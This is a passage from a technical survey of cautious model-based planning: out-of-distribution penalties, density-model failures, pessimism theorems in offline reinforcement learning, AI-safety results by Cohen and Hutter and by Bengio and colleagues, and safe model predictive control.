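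Mahalanobis distance takes less computation. It summarizes the data by their mean and covariance and measures how far a point lies from the mean, relative to the spread of the data in that direction. It fails on the track because the mean position, 1.5 meters, is in the middle of the gap, so that point counts as the most familiar.

A density model can represent more complicated shapes. It assigns a density p(x) to every point, and the planner penalizes −log p(x). One common type is the normalizing flow, an invertible network f trained to turn the data into a standard bell curve. Its density is

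log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p₀ is the bell curve and the last term corrects for how much f stretches space around x.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild the kind of input it was trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar input. If the layer is too wide, however, the network can copy almost anything, including unfamiliar inputs.

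Suh and colleagues start from a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbor distance. For recorded points xᵢ, it is

d(x)² = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) + C,

where σ sets the amount of smoothing and the constant C keeps the result positive. As σ shrinks to zero, the formula approaches half the squared distance to the nearest point. Up to a constant, it also equals −σ² log p_σ(x), where p_σ is the density of the data after adding random noise with standard deviation σ. Distance and likelihood are then the same measurement on different scales.

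A planner that improves its actions by following gradients needs only the slope of log p_σ, known as the score. To learn it, Suh and colleagues take a recorded point x, add noise to get x′, and train a network to output (x − x′)/σ², which points back toward the original. With enough noisy copies, the output approaches the score. The planner no longer has to search the dataset or compute a likelihood. It maximizes

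Σₜ rₜ + βσ² Σₜ log p_σ(sₜ, aₜ),

where β plays the role of λ.

The amount of smoothing, σ, affects where the penalty is lowest. If two recorded points are 2 meters apart and σ is 1 meter or more, the penalty is lowest halfway between them, where there are no data. If σ is 0.1 meters, it is lowest almost exactly at the two points. Suh and colleagues therefore reduce σ as the search proceeds. They prove that with this reduction, gradient descent on the exact smoothed distance, without any reward, ends at a recorded point, but the proof doesn't cover the learned score.

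In their simulated pole swing-up, gradient search did worse than CEM when both penalized ensemble disagreement, a result they attribute to local minima. With the score-based penalty, the planner swung the pole up while staying within the range of the data. They also tested a planner in which each action was a 32 × 32 pixel image. Plans that penalized disagreement got stuck on unrealistic images, while the score-based plans stayed close to the data and worked when executed. The gradients are slow to compute, taking one to two seconds per planning iteration.

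On D4RL, a standard collection of recorded simulator data, their planner had a higher average score than MOPO on seven of nine datasets. This is weak evidence that penalizing distance works better than penalizing disagreement, since MOPO trains a policy in advance and doesn't penalize disagreement directly. A fair comparison would change only the penalty, as the swing-up and image tests did.

### When a density model prefers foreign images

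Density models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained a flow model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image. Two other kinds of density model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. A planner that used such likelihoods to measure familiarity would steer toward the unfamiliar images.

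One explanation is that, in many dimensions, the data may never come near the point of highest density. A standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its center, but almost all samples from it lie about 55 units away (the square root of 3,072). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether a likelihood is typical of the training data, and treat unusually high values as suspicious too. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, show that a region can have high density but almost no probability if it is thin enough. They detect such regions by estimating the number of directions in which the model's distribution varies around a point.

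Nearest-neighbor distance has a similar weakness when applied to raw pixels. In the bell-curve example, two random samples are about 78 units apart, but the center is 55 units from either. So a featureless gray image could be closer to the training photographs than the photographs are to one another.

Better training of the density model doesn't remove the problem. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity for the average log-likelihoods of familiar images P and foreign images Q under a model p:

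E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how badly the model fits a set of images, and H is entropy, a measure of how varied they are. A perfect model has KL(P‖p) = 0, but the left side can still be negative if the foreign images are much less varied than the training images. To fix this, Kim and Yoon add noise to each image before the flow scores it, with more noise for images less similar to the training set. The method worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise. The only information the flow then received about the image was its similarity to its nearest training example, so a planner might as well use that similarity directly.

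Newer density models have the same trouble with pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. Applying the estimate to features from a good pretrained encoder has helped more. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) measured how often a detector ranks a random foreign image as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over four foreign datasets, diffusion likelihood scored 93% with features from the encoder DINOv2 and 64% with features from another encoder, MAE. Nearest-neighbor distance scored 93% and 67%.

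The encoder therefore made far more difference than the estimator. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion from 59 combinations of encoder and task. As encoders improved, the simple Mahalanobis distance caught up with a diffusion-based detector. But these tests used real images and text, whereas a planner has to judge states that its own model predicted, often in the latent space of a small encoder trained on a single task.

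### Why the action has to be included

Predicted latent states can look familiar even when the prediction is nonsense. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid two regions but never enters one of them in the training data. When the world model predicts a drive into that region, the car in the prediction suddenly reappears somewhere safe. The model learned to produce latent states like those in its training data, and it often does so even when its input is unlike anything in that data.

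A density over latent states alone would rate the car's new position as familiar, and the state before the jump may look familiar too. The data lack that action in that state, so the planner has to score the pair (z, a). It also has to score every step, because the rest of the rollout after the jump can consist of ordinary actions in ordinary states. The failing plans in Tian and colleagues' cube task fit this pattern, since almost all their predicted end states lay close to the training data.

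Seo and colleagues apply an ensemble to these pairs and use the Jensen-Rényi divergence to measure how much its members disagree. In their comparison of detectors, this disagreement measure reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.92 and 0.77 for two density estimates.

Including the action doesn't help if feature collapse in the encoder has already removed what made the observation unfamiliar. If the encoder gives an image of a glass door nearly the same latent state as an image of an open doorway, the state, the action and all the predictions will look familiar, and the models will agree. Reconstruction error might expose the problem, because a decoder would rebuild an open doorway that doesn't match the camera image. This check works only for the current observation, since a predicted state has no camera image to compare it with.

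### Data support in latent planners

Several planners from 2025 and 2026 try to keep the search within the support of the data, the region that the data cover. The most direct proposal comes from You, Zhang and colleagues (2026). In *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, they suggest adding λr̂ to a plan's predicted cost, where r̂ estimates how far the predicted latent state lies from the data. They call a plan with a low predicted cost and a high true cost a "hole", and point out that a model with no error on its training data can still have deep holes elsewhere. Their r̂ depends only on the predicted state, so it would miss the jumping car. Their analysis assumes linear latent dynamics, in which an extreme action leads to an extreme state, but a neural network may predict a familiar state instead.

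LePlanner, the system of Bansal and colleagues, scores actions together with their context. It uses LeWorldModel, a latent world model trained on camera images, and a separate density model β(b | C) of action blocks b given recent latent states C. A block's score is its negative log density divided by its number of dimensions, and the threshold c is the level that 95% of real blocks stay below. The penalty for a block is

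max(0, score − c)²,

so it is zero for blocks that are reasonably common in the data. Bansal and colleagues apply this penalty while training a network that proposes plans, which makes their results indirect evidence about penalties at deployment.

The results still show that a task score can be a poor measure of familiarity. On Push-T, an early version of the network succeeded in 52% of 50 episodes with the penalty and 50% without it, a difference well within chance. But the share of action blocks outside the data's support was 19% with the penalty and 65% without it.

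Other methods restrict the candidates instead of penalizing them. In *VPFlow* (2026), a generative model trained on the data turns random noise into actions, and the planner searches over the noise. Every candidate is then an action this model could produce, so the planner needs no penalty weight to keep actions near the data. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) learns compressed descriptions of actions and uses their distribution in the data as a constraint. Limiting single actions may not be enough, though, since it didn't help CEM in the cube task.

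A planner's measure of progress can also lead it away from the training data. Latent planners often use the straight-line distance between the predicted and goal latent states, but that line can cross regions without data. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) instead measures distance along a graph that links neighboring training states.

Pham and Bera's *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) shows this pull in a Push-T example. CEM's plan had a lower latent cost than an expert's (4.40 compared with 4.75), but its largest action was 2.3 times the expert's largest. Pham and Bera's planner, LEAP, also requires quantities decoded from the predicted end state, such as positions, to match the goal. Across four tasks, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials, compared with 77.5% for CEM with the same world model.

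Most of that gain came from changes other than the decoded-state term. In a separate set of trials, CEM reached 77.0%, LEAP without the term reached 91.0%, and LEAP with it reached 96.5%. The term is closer to a disagreement signal than to a measure of data support, since it checks whether two descriptions of the same outcome both match the goal. Pham and Bera state that it does not certify that a plan stays within the data.

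### Which signal to penalize

The main advantage of distance from the data is that it doesn't rely on the models' errors being different. On the icy track, it is the only one of the two signals that gives a warning. It can also limit how wrong a prediction may be. If the model's error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

error at x ≤ error at the nearest recorded point + L × distance.

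With L = 0.2 meters per second per meter, the error increases by at most 0.1 meters per second in the middle of the gap. Suh and colleagues propose estimating L from pairs of recorded points. But those pairs can't include the ice, so the bound is least dependable where a gap contains an abrupt change.

Disagreement has the advantage of measuring the predictions themselves. New wallpaper may put an image far from the data without changing how a robot's arm moves, and models that have learned to ignore wallpaper will still agree. Disagreement also allows extrapolation where the models have learned a sound rule, which matters in large state spaces. An arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million configurations, so nearly every useful plan passes through some that nobody recorded. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their distance penalty discourages such extrapolation even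 when the networks have learned the right structure.

A planner can use both signals by subtracting λ₁ΣD + λ₂Σd² from a plan's predicted return, where D is disagreement and d is distance from the data. It would then avoid both the wedge and the gap, but it would raise the false alarms of both signals and need two weights. It can instead reject plans that go beyond a fixed distance from the data and penalize disagreement among the rest. This suits an agent that must stay in familiar states, because the distance limit excludes the gaps where agreement is least informative, and the disagreement penalty handles contacts and sharp switches inside the covered region. The limit applies only to the steps the planner simulates, whereas Lyapunov density models also estimate whether the agent can remain in well-covered states afterward.

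Even using both signals doesn't help with mislabeled data like those in the Wall task, because a bad plan can have many recorded examples nearby and the models can agree on it.

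## Proofs about the performance of cautious plans

Disagreement and distance from the data don't directly measure a model's error, so proofs about cautious planning assume a penalty at least as large as the error in a plan's predicted return. Under this assumption, a short argument proves a limit on how much return the planner can lose.

### The basic inequality

Let V(p) be the return that plan p would actually earn, and V̂(p) the return that the model predicts. Suppose the designer knows a bound B(p) on the error, so that for every plan

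|V̂(p) − V(p)| ≤ B(p).

The planner chooses the plan p̂ with the highest value of V̂(p) − B(p). Then, for any other plan p,

V(p̂) ≥ V̂(p̂) − B(p̂) ≥ V̂(p) − B(p) ≥ V(p) − 2B(p).

The first step holds because the prediction for p̂ is too high by at most B(p̂), and the second because p̂ has the highest score. The third holds because the prediction for p is too low by at most B(p). The chosen plan p̂ therefore earns at least as much as any other plan p, minus 2B(p). One B(p) is the penalty on p, and the other allows for the prediction for p being too low.

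| Plan | True return V | Predicted return V̂ | Error bound B | Score V̂ − B | V − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 10.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Promising | 14 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Trap | −5 | 15 | 20 | −5 | −45 |

A planner that relied only on predictions would choose the trap and lose 5 points. The cautious planner chooses the familiar plan and earns 10. The inequality guarantees that it earns at least 8, the highest number in the last column. It earns 4 points less than the promising plan would have, and this gap could have been at most 8.

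The trap's error bound has no effect on the guarantee, which would still be 8 if that bound were 2,000. Without the penalty, the same reasoning gives only V(p̂) ≥ V(p) − B(p) − B(p̂). The possible loss then depends on the error of whichever plan the search picks, and search tends to pick plans with large errors.

How much a cautious planner can lose therefore depends on how well the data cover good plans. Suppose B(p) = 10/√n, where n is the number of recorded runs similar to p. If the best plan has 4 such runs, the planner may lose up to 10 points compared with that plan. With 400 runs, it can lose at most 1 point. Thousands of extra recordings of poor plans would not lower either limit.

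Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this derivation in a footnote of *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They believe it was already folklore and note that it holds for any problem structure.

The inequality assumes that the planner finds the highest-scoring plan and that the agent carries out the whole plan. Real planners can break both assumptions. A search such as CEM may miss the highest-scoring plan, and if its choice scores ε below the best, the guarantee drops by ε. MPC replans before the agent finishes each plan, so the inequality applies to each new plan separately, and these guarantees don't combine into a guarantee for the whole run. They also cover only return, and guarantees about which states the agent visits need different proofs.

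### Theorems from offline learning

Most published theorems are about policies trained in advance on a fixed dataset, so they are indirect evidence about planners. They use the same inequality, with policies in place of plans.

Yu and colleagues derive B for MOPO by comparing the model with the real environment one step at a time. Let u(s, a) be at least as large as the model's error in predicting what follows action a in state s, and let c be a constant that converts this error into lost return. Then the error in a policy's predicted return is at most

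B(π) = λ Σₜ γᵗ u(sₜ, aₜ), with λ = γc,

averaged over rollouts in the model. Subtracting λu from every reward therefore amounts to subtracting B from the return, and MOPO's theorem follows: the trained policy earns at least V(π) − 2B(π) for every policy π. One such π is the policy that collected the data. The model should be accurate where that policy goes, so Yu and colleagues expect training to do at least about as well.

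Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, divide a policy's loss into three parts. One comes from imperfect optimization and another from the model's errors along the best policy's path. The third, which they call spurious correlation, arises because the algorithm chooses its policy using the same data that produced the errors. This is the winner's curse again, and a valid penalty eliminates it.

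Their algorithm works backward from the last time step and subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) from the estimated value of each action. With a probability chosen in advance, Γ must bound the error for all states, actions and steps at once. When it does,

loss ≤ 2 Σₕ E[Γ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where the average E runs over the states and actions that the best policy would encounter. If the environment has a finite number of states and no randomness, the penalty for a state and action recorded N times is β/√(N + 1), where β is a scaling constant. It comes to β/10 after 99 visits and β/100 after 9,999. Only visits along the best policy's path count, so the algorithm can learn a good policy from a dataset full of bad behavior, provided that the good path also appears often enough. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, similarly show that a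 conservative method can, in certain settings, find the approximately best policy within the region the data explore.

Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss. For any algorithm, there is an environment and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the loss to the uncertainty along the best path is at least a fixed constant. The upper and lower bounds differ by the factor β, which can be large. Both assume that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act, so neither applies to a road that has iced over since the data were recorded.

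Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, don't need an error bound for each state and action, which they note is available only for special types of model. They find the model that fits the data best, keep every candidate model that makes similar predictions on the recorded states and actions, and choose the policy with the highest return under the worst of these models. If the true model is among those kept, the worst-case return W(π) is never above the true return. The chosen policy π̂ has the highest W, so for any other policy π,

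V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π) − W(π).

The loss depends only on how pessimistic the remaining models can be about π. With n recorded transitions and |M| candidate models, it is at most

c₃/(1 − γ)² × √(C ln(c₂|M|/δ)/n),

with probability 1 − δ, where c₂ and c₃ are unspecified constants. C compares a model's squared error along π's path with its squared error on the data. Suppose a good policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the dataset. C can then be as high as 100, and the bound calls for 100 times as much data as it would for a policy whose behavior matched the dataset exactly.

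"Partial coverage" in the title means that C has to be finite only for the policy used as the comparison. Earlier theorems required a finite C for every policy, so the data collector would have to visit everything. Partial coverage can still be hard to satisfy, because the ratio of visits can become extremely large when states are continuous, and Uehara and Sun acknowledge that the guarantee is then vacuous. For practical computation, they use a different algorithm that samples one model at a time from a Bayesian posterior. It has no explicit penalty, and its guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

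### Hard and soft worst cases

Solving a robust Markov decision process means finding the policy with the best worst-case return. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The robust version has several possible sets of transition probabilities instead of one, and a policy's value is its return under the least favorable set.

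Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, credit this approach to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published it in 2005. Cohen and Hutter object that it assumes approximate knowledge of every transition, which an agent could get only by observing the failures it should avoid. They also mention a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

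An uncertainty penalty can be written as a worst case too. Suppose the models predict an average return of R̄ with standard deviation S, and the true return is R̄ + zS for some unknown z. If an imaginary opponent could choose any z between −λ and λ, the worst return would be R̄ − λS, which is the lower confidence bound. Now let the opponent choose any z at all, but add z²/(4λ) to the planner's score as the price of an implausible choice. The opponent does the most damage with z = −2λS, and the score becomes

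R̄ − 2λS² + λS² = R̄ − λS².

A variance penalty is therefore a soft worst case, in which less plausible bad possibilities count for less. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "soft robustness" for penalties on disagreement in general.

λ sets the severity of a penalty on the standard deviation. For the earlier plan C, the lower confidence bound equals the worst prediction when λ is about 1.41. A smaller λ gives a score above the worst prediction, and a larger one gives a score below every model's prediction. For plan A, the bound equals the worst prediction at λ = 0.91, so no single λ reproduces the worst-case rule for every plan.

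### When disagreement stands in for the error bound

These theorems don't apply automatically to a planner that uses ensemble disagreement, because nothing ensures that λS is as large as the error. For the earlier plan whose return all five models overestimated by about 10 points, S is only 0.32, so λ would have to be about 32 for λS to be a valid bound. Plan A's B would then be 17.3, and the theorem would guarantee only that the planner's true return is at most 34.6 points below A's.

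A bound that is slightly too small does limited harm. If every error is at most B(p) + b, where b is the part that B leaves out, the same three steps give

V(p̂) ≥ V(p) − 2B(p) − 2b.

So with an unmodeled error of half a point, the agent loses at most one more point. But b has to be at least as large as the worst violation among all the plans the search could choose, and the search favors plans that the model overrates. If B holds for 99% of plans and CEM evaluates 9,000, about 90 will violate it.

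The bound needs a larger multiplier to hold for all the plans at once. For k options whose returns are estimated from independent samples, Xiao and colleagues use √(2 ln(k/δ)), where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails for any option. With δ = 0.05, the multiplier rises from 2.4 for one option to 4.9 for 9,000. Even this formula assumes that the options are fixed in advance, whereas CEM's later candidates depend on the model's predictions for earlier ones.

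The constants in the theorems can also be so large that the theorems guarantee almost nothing. In MOPO's bound, c can be the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and λ is 99. Suppose u is 0.01 at every step, which here means that the model puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong next states. Then 2B is 198, which is nearly the whole range of possible returns, from −100 to 100.

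This measure of error also penalizes near misses harshly when there is no randomness. A model that predicts a single next state and misses by a millimeter has put all of the probability in the wrong place. Yu and colleagues offer a version that measures distance instead, but it requires a limit on how quickly a state's value changes with position, and they consider that limit generally impossible to verify.

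Jin and colleagues set β = c·d·H·√ln(2dHK/ξ) for a class of linear problems, where H is the number of steps, K the number of recorded trajectories, d the number of features, ξ the permitted failure probability and c an unspecified constant. A small environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 25 steps has d = 400. With ξ = 0.05 and c = 1, the bound would fall below the highest possible return of 25 only after about 15 billion recorded trajectories, all of them along the best path. Dividing the data among the time steps reduces d to its square root in the formula for β. Uehara and Sun's bound requires less data. For γ = 0.99, a million candidate models, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, it becomes informative at about 170,000 transitions if the unspecified constants are also 1.

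In practice, designers choose λ by hand. Yu and colleagues recommend a larger value if the uncertainty estimate understates the true error and a smaller one if it overstates it, which requires knowing something about that error. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* observes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it. This happened in Yu and colleagues' own tests on a Hopper dataset that contained runs by a fully trained policy, where simple imitation of the data scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. The result doesn't contradict their theorem, because the practical algorithm doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but it shows how little protection the theorem gives when those conditions aren't met.

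### Is caution the only optimal choice?

Jin and colleagues call pessimism minimax optimal, meaning that, up to certain factors, no other method does better in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues show that this doesn't single pessimism out. They study bandits, which are problems with only one decision. An algorithm sees nᵢ noisy rewards from each of k options, called arms, and then picks one arm for good. They score each arm by

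average reward + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, α = 0 gives the plain average, and a positive α rewards uncertainty. Every α from −√(2 ln(k/δ)) to +√(2 ln(k/δ)) provably has nearly the same worst-case guarantee. The expected loss is at most 12√(ln(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the number of rewards recorded for the least-tried arm. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

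The rules tie in the worst case because the cautious rule does badly when the rarely tried arm is the best one, and the optimistic rule does badly when that arm is poor. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem.

They do find reasons to prefer caution. A cautious rule works well if the data cover at least one good arm, whereas an optimistic rule does so only if the data cover all the arms that are worse than some good one. If a random half of the arms have plentiful data and the rest have one observation each, the cautious rule has the better theoretical bound at least half the time with two arms and at least 99.6% of the time with ten. In simulations comparing actual losses, the cautious rule's share of wins also approached 100% as the number of arms grew.

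Xiao and colleagues disagree with Jin and colleagues mostly about how to measure performance. Jin and colleagues divide the loss by the uncertainty along the best path, so that failing where the data contain little information about good behavior doesn't count against a method. Xiao and colleagues' first result uses the worst case without this adjustment. When they weight each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value, the cautious rule is again nearly optimal, and the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse.

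The right measure of performance depends on whether the data are likely to contain good behavior. Recordings of competent drivers probably do, but the logs of a poor controller may not. If the agent has to stay in familiar states for safety, the tie in worst-case return doesn't matter, because the optimistic rule achieves it by favoring the arms with the least data. These bandit rules also commit to one arm, unlike agents that can try an unseen option at deployment and adapt.

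### Two results from AI safety theory

Cohen and Hutter describe an idealized agent that applies caution while it acts. It begins with a countable set of world models, each with a positive prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step it lists the models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches β (not the β of Jin and colleagues). It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over the listed models. It lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action instead if the mentor would get a sufficiently higher return than the cautious policy under a randomly drawn model, or if every policy has a worst-case return of zero.

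Their main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. Nobody has to describe E to the agent. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. Here μ_E is a world model that matches the real environment until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterward, and w(μ_E) is its prior probability.

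The proof works because no observation made before E can distinguish μ_E from the true model. The evidence therefore never lowers μ_E's probability relative to the true model's, and if β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays on the list. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case return of zero. The agent chooses a plan with a positive worst-case return if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

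A trained ensemble has no such protection, because five networks fitted to the same data are unlikely to include one that predicts disaster after an event absent from the data. Cohen and Hutter's agent is safe because its set of models is large enough to contain that prediction for every event that a computer can recognize within a given limit on time and memory. The theorem also requires that the set include the true environment and that this environment's rewards stay above some positive minimum.

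The set is so large that the guarantee requires extreme caution. If w(μ_E) is one in a billion, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in a hundred billion. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model, and μ_E along with it, gains probability before the agent takes over.

They also prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They give no limit on how long this takes. Computing the agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and they only hope that practical approximations would keep the guarantees.

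*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safety filter that rejects an action when the probability of harm might be too high. The filter uses a set of theories about the world. Each theory τ has a probability P(τ) given the data and implies a probability h(τ) that the action causes harm. The filter selects the theory τ̃ with the highest product P(τ) × h(τ) and uses h(τ̃) as its estimate of the probability of harm.

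Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and imply harm probabilities of 1%, 10% and 20%. Multiplying each theory's probability by its harm probability gives 0.006, 0.03 and 0.02. The second product is the largest, so the filter uses that theory's harm probability, 10%. The average over the theories, weighted by their probabilities, would be 5.6%, and the worst case would be 20%. If the theories were equally probable, the filter would use the worst case.

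By the choice of τ̃, its product is at least as large as the true theory's:

P(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*) h(τ*).

Once the true theory τ* is the most probable one, P(τ̃) can't exceed P(τ*), so h(τ̃) must be at least h(τ*). From then on, the filter never underestimates the probability of harm. Before then it can. In the example, the 10% estimate would be too low if the third theory were true.

Bengio and colleagues prove that this point arrives eventually if the set of theories is countable, the true theory has a positive prior probability and the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution. For data that aren't independent, such as successive observations from one run of a robot, they derive other bounds, which hold only with a certain probability and generally become looser as that probability rises.

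The filter needs the probabilities of all the theories, which can rarely be computed exactly for rich models. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to deal with errors in approximating them, and they leave to future work how to build a process that generates data about harm. Their theorem for independent data doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so an operator couldn't tell whether the guarantee had taken effect.

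## Proofs about remaining in familiar states

A bound on return does not restrict which individual states the agent visits. Proving that the agent stays in familiar states requires a different argument, and usually a different kind of planner.

### What a soft penalty guarantees

A penalty of λ per unit of uncertainty is soft, because enough predicted reward can outweigh it. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted return of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and an unfamiliar plan has an uncertainty of 4. With λ = 2, the unfamiliar plan's three extra units of uncertainty lower its score by 6 points, so the planner chooses it if its predicted return exceeds 16. Model error alone can inflate the predicted return by that much.

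The penalty does imply a limit of sorts. If V̂ is a plan's predicted return and U its uncertainty, the chosen plan p̂ scores at least as high as any other plan p, so

U(p̂) ≤ U(p) + (V̂(p̂) − V̂(p))/λ.

If predicted returns can't exceed 100, then λ = 2 limits the chosen plan's uncertainty to 1 + 90/2 = 46, which excludes very little. A λ above 30 would rule out the unfamiliar plan at any predicted return. It would also make the planner reject a plan with an uncertainty of 1.1 and a predicted return 2 points higher than the familiar plan's.

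A hard limit, like the cut-off described earlier, avoids this trade-off, but the agent may then reach a state from which no plan satisfies the limit.

### How replanning leads into a trap

In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) construct a case where this happens even though the planner knows the dynamics and the data distribution exactly. In a small version of it, an agent starts at position 0 in a corridor that runs from −3 to 3. It earns a point for each step right and loses one for each step left. The training data contain 800 moves:

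- 100 steps right from each of the positions 0, 1 and 2
- 100 steps left from each of the positions 0, −1 and −2
- 100 cases of staying put at −3
- 100 different moves at position 3, with one example of each

The planner looks three moves ahead and accepts only moves with at least 80 examples. A plan of three steps right meets this minimum and earns 3 points, so the agent takes the first step and replans from position 1. The data contain no steps left from there, and two more steps right would take the agent to position 3, where no move has more than one example. Every three-move plan from position 1 therefore includes a move with too few examples.

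A planner that looked four moves ahead would have gone left, but Kang and colleagues prove that for any planning horizon, a long enough corridor creates the same trap. Extending the horizon also takes more computing time and lets model errors accumulate.

### Plans that end somewhere safe

Control engineers avoid such traps by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the agent indefinitely. In the corridor, position −3 can serve as the terminal set, with a controller that makes the agent stay put. A three-move plan from 0 must then go left. The aim is recursive feasibility, meaning that an agent with a valid plan now will also have one at the next step.

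*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) applies this to a partly understood system, using a method called SafeMPC. A known formula describes the system's main dynamics, and a Gaussian process learns the formula's error.

1. Compute a region that contains the next state with high probability. Its size depends on βσ, where σ is the Gaussian process's standard deviation and β is a safety factor, plus an allowance for approximating curved dynamics by straight lines.
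2. Compute the region that the agent could reach from anywhere in the first one, and repeat to the end of the plan. Engineers call these regions reachable sets.
3. Accept the plan only if every region lies within the permitted states, every action is within its limits, and the last region lies inside the terminal set.
4. Execute the first action and look for a new plan. If none qualifies, continue with the old plan, and hand over to the backup controller when it ends.

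The proof depends on the last step. The old plan accounts for every state in its regions, so following it from any of those states leads the agent to the terminal set. Koller and colleagues prove that an agent that starts in the terminal set satisfies all its constraints forever, with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen δ.

The regions grow along a rollout, as errors do. With 10 centimeters of new error per step and a growth factor of 1.2, the region extends 10, 22, 36, 54 and 74 centimeters to either side of the prediction after one to five steps. A terminal set that extends 50 centimeters to either side can contain the final region of a three-step plan but not that of a four-step plan. Koller and colleagues slow the growth by planning feedback rules that correct deviations as they arise. If the corrections halved existing errors at every step, the region would never extend more than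 20 centimeters to either side. In their simulated pendulum task, four-step plans explored best, while the final region of five-step plans was often too large.

The theorem covers only whether the agent satisfies the constraints, so it doesn't ensure that the agent stays in familiar states. In the pendulum task, the planner chose the states where the model's uncertainty, σ, was highest among those from which it could still return safely. To keep an agent in familiar states, the designer would have to define the permitted states as those the data cover, or limit σ itself.

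The calibrated error bound is the assumption most likely to fail. The model's error must stay below βσ for all states and actions at once, and computing β requires a limit on how complicated the unknown dynamics are, which an engineer rarely has. Koller and colleagues think the theoretical β may be too conservative and set it to 2 in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover those runs.

### Margins that widen with uncertainty

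Guaranteed regions are slow to compute and often much too large. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, give up the strict guarantee for speed. They approximate each predicted state by a bell curve and move every constraint inward by a multiple of its standard deviation. On a race track that extends a distance r to either side of its centerline, the predicted position has to stay within

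r − √(χ² · v)

of the centerline, where v is the variance of the position in its least certain direction and χ² sets the required confidence. Hewing and colleagues used χ² = 1, which gives a margin of one standard deviation.

Hewing and colleagues tested this on remote-controlled race cars that replanned every 20 milliseconds. The average lap time fell from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds, and the cars' paths became more consistent. The comparison controller neither learned from data nor kept a margin, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of caution from that of a better model. The researchers credit both. Each plan covered 0.6 seconds, with margins only for the first 0.4, and had no terminal set. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a car will enter a corner slowly enough to stay on the track.

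Their simulation of an underwater vehicle shows why a strict constraint also needs a good model. A controller with a simple linear model violated its pitch limit both times its target changed. The penalty for violations was steep enough to prevent any that the controller could foresee and avoid, but the model left out the relevant friction.

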